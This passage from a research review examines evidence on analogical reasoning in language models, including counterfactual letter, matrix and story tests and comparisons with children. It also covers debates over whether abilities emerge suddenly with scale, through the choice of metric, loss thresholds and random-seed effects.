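Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices in two ways. They replaced the digits with symbols, leaving out progressions because symbols have no natural order, and they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell, as here:

```
[3] [3] [3]
[7] [ ] [7]
[4] [4] [4]
```

They also made two changes to the harder story problems, in which the matching stories are about different things. They swapped the order of the two candidate stories, and they paraphrased the correct one because they noticed that it often followed the original sentence by sentence. In one problem, a mule finds some pears, suspects they are rotten, wants to find out, and can't reach them. In the correct match, a girl finds some records, suspects they are bad, wants to find out, and can't afford them. The events come in the same order and in similar sentences,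 so a solver could match the sentences without following the causes.

| Problems | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Digit matrices, blank moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Stories, correct answer first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, correct answer second | 78% | 72% |
| Stories, original wording, both orders | 78% | 86% |
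| Stories, correct answer paraphrased | 70% | 72% |

Replacing the digits with symbols barely lowered GPT-4's score. It evidently did not need familiar runs of digits to find these rules, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that it had memorised the answers. Moving the blank lowered its score by 33 points, while people did slightly better than before. GPT-3.5 scored within half a point of GPT-4 on all three kinds of matrix, so OpenAI's improvements between the two models did not help here.

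The story results are weaker evidence because they come from only 18 stories. GPT-4 was always correct when the right answer came first and missed five when it came second. If order made no difference, all five misses would occur in the same position about one time in sixteen. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's own data show the same pattern, with 16 of 18 correct when the right answer came first and 11 when it came second, so the bias is probably real. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of both people and GPT-4. GPT-4's score fell more, but it was higher to begin with and stayed slightly higher, so the larger drop is weak evidence on whether GPT-4 reasons less robustly than people.

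### The counting reply

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To see that n has moved two places to r, a solver has to work out the letters' positions in an unfamiliar order, and language models are known to count badly. A model capable of the analogy could therefore still fail by miscounting the positions.

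They gave shuffled-alphabet problems to 196 people and to GPT-4, which got 21.7% right. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as the people (p = 0.92 for the difference). When told not to use code, that version scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning helped less and left it well below the people. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for distances of up to two places in either direction. It was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing within that range.

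In the problem above, the code would number the alphabet from k = 1 to p = 26, which turns f z t n → f z t r into 7 8 9 10 → 7 8 9 12. The second string, q a h v, becomes 13 14 15 16. Adding two to its last number gives 18, and the 18th letter of this alphabet is m.

Of the errors that remained, 38% followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Lewis and Mitchell had found only 22% for GPT-4 without code. However, the 38% and 39% come from different sets of problems, and people and GPT-4 may have chosen different alternative rules even though the share of such errors was similar.

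Answering an earlier version of the reply, Lewis and Mitchell objected that nobody needs to know a letter's number, only to find the letter in the list and see what comes before or after it. They had checked that GPT-4 could do this. It named the next letter correctly every time, even for letters that had moved, and the previous letter 97% of the time.

These results are compatible with the 10.8%, because the questions are different. The answer to "What comes after v?" is a letter, while the answer to "How far is it from n to r?" is a relation between two letters. An analogy requires both skills, since the solver has to find the step in the first string before applying it to the second. Webb and colleagues treat finding the step as an auxiliary skill, like eyesight in a reading test. But noticing that one letter comes two places after another is a large part of seeing what the two strings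 have in common. If that is only counting, not much of a simple letter analogy is left except applying the step to the new string.

Problems in the ordinary alphabet give some support to the counting account. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes a test in which the first of three letters moves back one place and the others stay the same. After two worked examples, a Gemma model got the changed letter right 23.6% of the time and the unchanged last letter every time. Its errors apparently came from taking the step, not from choosing which letter to leave unchanged, although copying a letter is also easier than shifting one.

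### Children and strange alphabets

A comparison with children tests the counting account more directly. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave short letter problems to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models. The problems used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet, and then a list of symbols. The models received the names of the Greek letters, such as "alpha". They had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

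| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did no better than most of the models with the Latin alphabet, but they did as well with symbols as with letters. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. Llama failed with symbols on both this test and the analogies, as expected under the counting account. Claude 3.5 named neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score still fell by 22 points between letters and symbols. GPT-4o named Greek neighbours well but still did worse on analogies in Greek. So for at least two of the models, trouble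 locating items in the list does not seem to fully explain the errors.

Petersen and colleagues interpret such failures as trouble with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation, which fits Claude's results better than the counting account does. The counting account could still be defended, because naming a neighbour may be easier than recognising a step, and Stevenson and colleagues did not ask the models to name intervals.

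The models' errors in this experiment also differed from people's, but in the opposite way from the errors in Lewis and Mitchell's. Adults and children never replaced a letter literally, as in q a h r, but the models did in 5% to 21% of their answers. A high rate of alternative rules was human-like on one set of problems but not on another, so the match between 38% and 39% is weak evidence that GPT-4 with code makes errors the way people do.

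Stevenson and colleagues found that larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, and markedly better on symbols. The clearest comparison is between the versions of Llama 3.1, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. More parameters seem to help with unfamiliar material, but even the largest Llama scored far below eight-year-olds on the symbols. In Lewis and Mitchell's tests, however, the newer GPT-4 scored slightly below GPT-3 on the simplest letter problems.

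### Whether writing code is human-like

Webb and colleagues concede that people don't write programs to count the items in a list. But they argue that GPT-4's approach is human-like in one respect, because it turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. People do this when they solve a puzzle by redescribing it, and GPT-4 turned the letters into numbers without being told to.

This is a good answer to the charge that GPT-4 merely repeats what it has read. Its training text is unlikely to contain these problems in this alphabet, and the model had to infer that position was the relevant property. But converting the letters to numbers also removes the feature that made the task counterfactual. Once the strings are 7 8 9 10 and 7 8 9 12, the problem is one of the most familiar kinds, and a model that could only continue familiar number patterns could finish it.

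It also matters how much of the analogy the code solved. According to Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions, which left the model to solve the analogy itself. Lewis and Mitchell describe programs that also calculated the differences between positions and used them to build the answer. In that case the model devised the method and the computer carried it out. A person who did the same would deserve credit for understanding the problem, but an experimenter would learn little about how that person solves analogies unaided. Lewis and Mitchell add that code helped less with sorting and with correcting a broken sequence, where converting letters into numbers is less useful.

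Code thus brought GPT-4 to human accuracy, while people solved the same problems without it. It did not bring GPT-4 to a human mechanism.

### What counting leaves unexplained

The reply deals only with letter strings. Difficulty with counting is a poor explanation for the errors when the blank was moved, since GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine possible cells. GPT-3.5 did so in six of the nine, so it may have been partly confused about the layout. Difficulty with counting also doesn't explain the preference for whichever story comes first.

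Research on next-word prediction offers another possibility. In *Embers of Autoregression*, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues traced several weaknesses of language models to this training, because the models did better when a task or text was more probable. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on the reasoning model o1. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the task or text was more probable.

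Matrix problems usually leave the last cell blank, so the answer is also the natural continuation of the text. When the blank is in the middle, the model has read past it before answering, and the answer is no longer the next item in the sequence. This would explain why moving the blank hurt the model's performance so much more than replacing every digit with a symbol, which left the layout unchanged. Lewis and Mitchell didn't test this explanation. People also reason better about familiar things, but moving the blank did not hurt their performance.

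### Newer models

Models have become much better at counting since GPT-4, at least when they reason before answering. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, asked six recent models how often a letter appears in real and invented words. The models were right 80.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it on. GPT-5.4 miscounted the w's in "waspbewwy" in all 100 attempts without reasoning and counted them correctly in all 100 with it.

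The two Claude models in the experiment were always right, even with reasoning off, but they usually spelled the word out in their replies, so they were still using test-time computation. The old weakness thus persists mainly in models that answer immediately. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models (versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) counted letters with close to the 33% accuracy expected from guessing.

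The counting that Webb and colleagues had in mind differs somewhat from counting the letters in a word. The shuffled alphabet reaches the model with its letters already separated, whereas a word may arrive as one or two tokens that hide its letters. Still, if trouble with counting caused GPT-4's errors, a current reasoning model should solve the shuffled-alphabet problems without using code.

There seems to be no published test of that prediction. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, knew of no systematic assessment of systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. Reasoning models do well on analogies in general. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 answered 89.6% of the analogical questions correctly and the largest Qwen 3 model 90.5%. But GPT-3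 also did well on analogies, and its limits appeared when it was tested on altered versions.

The closest thing to a test of newer models is in *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026), which used short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs. Given one story, a model had to rank 20 others by how well they matched it. Some of the wrong ones resembled it on the surface but made a different point. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both ranked a true match above a false one 89% of the time. Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 49% and 45%, about the same as guessing, so having eight times as many parameters made no difference between these small models. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 differ from the Llama models in many ways besides size, so their higher scores are weak evidence about the effect of size.

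McGovern and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals, to see whether Llama held information it failed to use. For the stories, it apparently held none. The probes and Llama's prompted answers both scored about 0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while the prompted answers of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.82. For parallel phrases in the sermons of Augustine, the probes scored 0.93 and the prompted answers only 0.18. The probes may have been detecting the phrases' positions rather than hidden knowledge, because parallel phrases usually stand close together and a program that used only the distance between them scored 0.98.

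The 89% result shows that the best models can usually match stories by their point. It can't establish whether they do so as robustly as people, because McGovern and colleagues tested no people and did not compare original stories with altered ones. The stories had also been public for years, so the memorisation objection applies to them too. Matrices with the blank moved would test the newest models better than shuffled alphabets, because a model could not solve them just by counting well.

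## Sudden jumps on benchmarks and the choice of metric

On the proverb stories, small models could only guess, while the best models were usually right. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of results with a similar pattern, mostly from families of models built in several sizes. Their definition of "emergent" in the threshold sense is the usual one. If abilities do appear this way, nobody can tell from today's models what larger ones will be able to do. But part of the effect may come from how researchers score the answers.

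### The catalogue of 2022

Much of the evidence came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In the tasks that Wei and colleagues plotted, each prompt contained two worked examples and a new problem. One task mixed addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers with multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3's accuracy stayed near zero until the model had 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, a family of models from Google, accuracy rose above zero at 68 billion. Another task was to unscramble a word, such as "apple" from "plepa". LaMDA models with up to about 27 billion parameters failed almost every time, and accuracy rose at about the same size as in arithmetic.

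These thresholds are only approximate. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, and the two largest had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues list the addition of four- and five-digit numbers as appearing at 175 billion, but steady improvement between those two sizes would have produced the same results.

Two members of the team sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by the shape of their curves. They judged 67 to be emergent. Of these, 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and 42 with PaLM, a later family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. Another 58 tasks improved smoothly, 45 stayed at chance in every model, and 40 fitted none of these descriptions. Analogical reasoning was among the five subjects with the highest share of emergent tasks. Sorting curves by eye leaves room for disagreement. Berti and colleagues report that identifying chemical elements scored high on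 "breakthroughness", the BIG-Bench creators' own measure of sudden improvement, but Wei's team classed the task as improving smoothly.

Factors other than size also mattered. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although it had used less training computation than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text or differences in architecture may explain this. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, lack of scale does seem to have been the problem. GPT-3 stayed at chance at every size, and its developers suspected the architecture, but the largest PaLM later beat chance without the change they had proposed.

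### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, an Outstanding Paper at that year's NeurIPS conference, proposed that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Their argument starts from the scaling law, in which loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. They leave out the constant L_inf, which is reasonable for arithmetic because a sum has only one right answer. The loss on each token of the answer is then:

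L(N) = (N_c/N)^alpha

The loss L(N) is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives the right token, so p = exp(−L(N)). This probability rises smoothly towards one as the model grows.

Now suppose that the answer is K tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, its chance of earning the point is p multiplied by itself K times:

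accuracy = p^K = exp(−K × L(N))

With ten tokens, the results are as follows.

| Chance p of each token being right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 removes one wrong token from the average answer, and so does raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. But the first step adds 8 percentage points to accuracy and the second adds 24. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might well conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task.

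Small test sets make the curve look even sharper. A model with p = 0.5 gets all ten tokens right about once in a thousand attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it would most likely score zero, the same as a model with no ability at all. The curve also looks sharper when a model family has few large models, because the points in between are missing.

Wei and colleagues pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where answers can't get partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. Suppose four successively larger models choose between two options and give the right one probabilities of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. The first two models score 0 and the last two score 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16.

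This explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole benchmark. The average score would rise gradually unless many questions crossed the threshold at about the same model size.

The formula p^K is also only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because errors are not independent. A model that cannot carry a digit may get several digits wrong in the same sum. If every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, a model with p = 0.9 would score 90% on ten-token answers instead of 35%, and the accuracy curve would be as smooth as the curve for p. So the explanation needed testing on real models.

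### Rescoring the models, and making jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four versions of GPT-3 then available, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger when the answer had four or five digits and every digit had to be right. They then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. For 4237 + 5486, which is 9723, the answer 9733 has an edit distance of one if each digit is a token. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

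They also generated more problems so that they could measure very low accuracies. Even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^K predicts. This is probably their best evidence, because it shows some ability in small models even with the all-or-nothing score.

The edit-distance result is weaker. Four models are few points for a smooth curve, particularly when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Edit distance can also give credit for estimating rather than adding. A model that couldn't carry would still get the first digit right if it estimated the sum above as a little under ten thousand. Edit distance could therefore improve steadily even if a model learned to estimate first and to add later.

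Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed which metrics produced the jumps on BIG-Bench. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical step from one size to the next. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-annotated list, two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. That percentage would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. LaMDA's outputs were public, so the team could make a more direct comparison. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

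They add that some jumps may be due to chance, since BIG-Bench offers so many curves. They put the number of combinations of task, metric and model family at about a million. Their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000, which is still a large number.

In a third set of experiments, they deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps by requiring transformers to classify three handwritten characters in a row correctly, and another kind of network to classify up to ten digits correctly.

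The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but they can't show that this explains any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some of the claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages.

### When partial credit is the wrong measure

Wei's team had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers fell in small LaMDA models while their accuracy stayed near chance. Both teams therefore agree that small models can improve in ways that accuracy does not measure. Wei's team still called the abilities emergent because they could not predict from the loss at what size accuracy would rise.

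Wei and colleagues had also tried giving partial credit on three tasks, with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, and the jumps remained. The BLEU and ROUGE results are weaker evidence against the mirage explanation than they appear, because these metrics are less gradual than their partial credit suggests. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU multiplies together scores for matching runs of one to four words, so a correct three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four. The simulations did not cover BLEURT, so they don't account for the jumps that remained under that metric.

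Whether partial credit is appropriate depends on what the answer is for. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit does not arrive, and a computer program with one wrong token may not run. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policy, where the question may be whether a model can complete a dangerous task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best metric depends on human preferences. In the ten-token example, the model with p = 0.7 is almost useless and the one with p = 0.95 is right more often than not. The ability grew gradually but still became useful over a fairly short range of model sizes.

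A smooth curve drawn after the results are known is also not a forecast. To predict a future model's exact-match accuracy on a task, one has to know what p, its per-token accuracy, will be on that task. If the forecast for p is 0.95 but the true value could be between 0.93 and 0.97, ten-token accuracy could be between 48% and 74%. The scaling law does not supply p for a particular task either, because it concerns average loss.

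### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

A year after the mirage paper, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that smoother metrics were not enough to make performance predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, they tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed the computation used in training.

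On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, they first measured the log-probability a model gave the right answer out of everything it might have written. This had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the listed options, as multiple-choice scoring does, only 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

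Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong options, as well as how much it gives the right one. If it gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and each of the three wrong ones 0.2, it answers correctly. If it gives the right option 0.4 and a single wrong one 0.6, it answers incorrectly. Larger models often give more probability to both the right option and plausible wrong ones. For example, a small model might give the right option 0.010 and the best wrong one 0.008, while a larger model gives them 0.05 and 0.07. The larger model gives the right option five times as much probability but gets the question wrong.

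These fluctuations do not simply cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to the right one. The Brier score does not solve the problem, since it too depends on the wrong options. LaMDA's curves looked smooth under the Brier score in 2023, but a curve can evidently look smooth without being predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question, though they don't know whether anyone can do this accurately.

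### How many scores follow a trend

Actual forecasts have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to pre-training loss. On 18 of them (39%), the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the score jumped, got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to read, or showed no trend.

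Small changes to the experiment could also change the trend. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in a second, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details. On a reading test, Lourie and colleagues could reverse which of two training collections seemed better by changing the text they used to measure the loss. Some irregular results may have simple explanations. One task, for example, seemed to have no trend in the second study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

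Others are more optimistic about predicting scores. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation when researchers control the conditions, as Krajewski and colleagues found in 2025. It also warns that post-training can change scores considerably without any change in pre-training computation, and that training on the test tasks can make scores look more predictable than they are. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns to predict the scores, but still describes reliable prediction as a challenge. A forecast may therefore work well for one benchmark and training recipe but be of little use for others.

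Part of the difficulty may come from careless experiments on small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings, so a badly tuned one makes the trend hard to see. But the law they recovered predicts loss, and to get from loss to abilities they assume that models trained on the same data to the same loss can do the same things. They also warn that small errors compound in extrapolation.

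### Forecasting a jump before it happens

Abilities that every existing model lacks are the hardest to forecast, because scores that are all at chance show no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues addressed this problem by fine-tuning models, or training them further on examples of the task. They used copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model, saved at different points in its training. These copies scored at or near chance on four benchmarks, while the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions scored above chance by the end of their training.

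Fine-tuning let weaker copies rise above chance, and more examples let still weaker ones do so. Snell and colleagues described each curve as a flat line that bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score at the floor, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the bend occurs. They then modelled how E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

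E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

The constants k, a and C come from fitting the curves. Reducing D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

The predictions for all four benchmarks fell within 0.1 of the true loss. The team also measured how far ahead the method worked by leaving out the later copies. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the team could predict the bend from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model past the bend. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judgements of grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

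A margin of 0.1 in loss can mean a large difference in model size. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models on a hard programming benchmark, they predicted a bend at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest version. Reaching that loss would require growing the model from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this prediction. The results on the four benchmarks are still useful, because most of the errors were well under 0.1 and smaller models need less growth to lower their loss by the same amount.

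Even so, a lead of about four times the computation is short. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's forecasts, which used models trained with a thousandth of the computation but covered only abilities that smaller models already had to some degree. They also do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already had.

Another approach is to look inside the network for early signs of an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and predicted when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, after "A B" and then another "A", a network that has learned induction predicts "B". The early sign was a component that attends to the previous token, which the network needs for induction. The networks formed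 this component in almost the same order as they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training run.

Howe made the predictions before collecting the data, but they concern when during training a network learns something, not how large it must be. In a further test, Howe prevented ten networks from learning induction but gave them another use for the same component. The component formed in all ten, so a forecast based on it alone would have been wrong every time. Adding a second condition removed the false alarms. The method works only when researchers already know an ability's internal precursors, and they know few of these for the tasks on Wei's list.

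## Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Many jumps disappear when researchers score the same answers on a continuous scale instead of as all-or-nothing. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases. Other jumps show up in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples, or inside the network. They don't all have the same cause, and some depend much less on the number of parameters than the plots of 2022 suggested.

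### A threshold in pre-training loss

The number of parameters is an awkward measure of scale, because a small network can outperform a larger one if it trains on more or better text. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, the set of exam questions, despite using less computation in training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring a model's progress by its pre-training loss instead.

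"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports on more than 30 models trained from scratch with the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same architecture. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers saved a copy of each of these models about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted the scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model scored about the same as a larger one that had reached the same loss with less text.

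On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, and then they improved. Du and colleagues therefore call an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. They write performance, with guessing counted as zero, as:

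performance = f(L) if L < eta, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the loss, eta is the threshold, and f is a function that rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of text, the scaling law gives L(N) = L_inf + (N_c/N)^alpha, so the condition L < eta is also a condition on the number of parameters:

N > N_c × (eta − L_inf)^(−1/alpha)

With the made-up constants used earlier (L_inf = 1.5, N_c = one billion, alpha = 0.1) and a loss threshold eta of 2.2, the ability appears at about 35 billion parameters. Training on more text would lower the loss at every size, so a smaller model could cross the same threshold. On this account, parameters and data affect the ability only through the loss they jointly produce, which is why one axis can represent both. The formula also suggests why thresholds in size are so hard to predict. Lowering eta from 2.2 to 2.1 would raise the required size to about 165 billion parameters.

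The formula does not require a jump at eta, because the function f can start from zero. On the four benchmarks, scores climbed gradually once they began to rise. The curve bends, like the curves Snell and colleagues fitted in their forecasts, and would look like a jump to anyone who tested only a few models on either side of the bend.

To check whether the metric caused the bend, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and the bend remained. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but this had little to do with knowledge. The full score adds up the squared errors on all four options, so a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses. None of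 the models did better than 0.75 before the threshold.

This is good evidence that the metric did not cause the bend on the two exams. The evidence is weaker for the mathematics problems, because the team tried the continuous metrics only on the exams. A solution with several steps scores zero if the final answer is wrong, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the flat part of the mathematics curve.

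The evidence for a common threshold also comes from only three training runs, because the other 28 models, which were smaller or trained on less text, never got past it. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this text and these tokens. Loss does not determine ability when models differ in post-training, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed.

### Easy and hard questions

A flat score can hide underlying changes. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared how 56 models answered the 14,042 questions in MMLU. They sorted the questions into ten groups by how much probability the models below the threshold gave to the right option. They then scored the models on each group with a version of the Brier score that ignores how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

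As training computation increased, the models at first got better at the easiest questions and worse at the hardest. Both trends later reversed, and they roughly cancelled out in the average. Overall performance began to rise sharply at about the point where results on the easy questions started improving again. Wu and Lo found similar patterns on five other benchmarks. Their gradual score smoothed the curve for one of them, a set of questions in Persian, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

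One of the hardest questions asks where heat doesn't flow. Small models preferred an answer that would be right without the "doesn't". This mistake requires some information about heat, so accuracy could well fall as models improve slightly, then rise once they improve enough to account for the negation.

The easy questions are more puzzling. Wu and Lo suggest that medium-sized models overfit, fitting accidental details of their training data, and that larger ones overcome this. But "easy" here means only that small models happened to favour the right option. One such question asks roughly how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, and the small models favoured the right answer, 90%, which was listed first. If small models tended to pick the first option, scores on such questions would fall as that tendency faded with scale, even without any loss of ability. Repeating the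 test with the options in a different order would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### The luck of the starting weights

Most plots of ability against size show only one training run at each size. Another run with the same design and data might have turned out differently, because a number called the random seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to add, using 200 seeds for each size of network. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote the answers backwards and received hints about which digits lined up, which made the task feasible.

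No network of the smallest size could add the longer numbers. At larger sizes, the runs split into a cluster that did well and a cluster that did badly, with the same data and settings in both. As the networks grew, more runs ended up in the high cluster. An invented example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 80% and the others score zero:

| Network | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
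|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| Medium | 45% | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 48% | 80% |

The chance of success and the average score both rise steadily, but someone who trained one network of each size could easily get scores of 0%, 0% and 80%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their real data. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, except for a sudden increase between two and three layers. In a similar experiment on counting, they could pick one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

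The runs also fell into two clusters under a continuous metric, the loss on the token that the network predicted worst in each sum. This loss measures how close the network came to getting the whole answer right. So all-or-nothing scoring did not create the split, and neither did a fixed size at which the ability switches on. There may still be a minimum size. In these experiments, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

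Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the team instead took two Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 restarts of the smaller model split into a group that scored near 0% on MMLU and a group that scored 25% or more. The larger model consistently scored around 25% or above. The smaller model's losses on the questions also formed clusters (p < 0.001).

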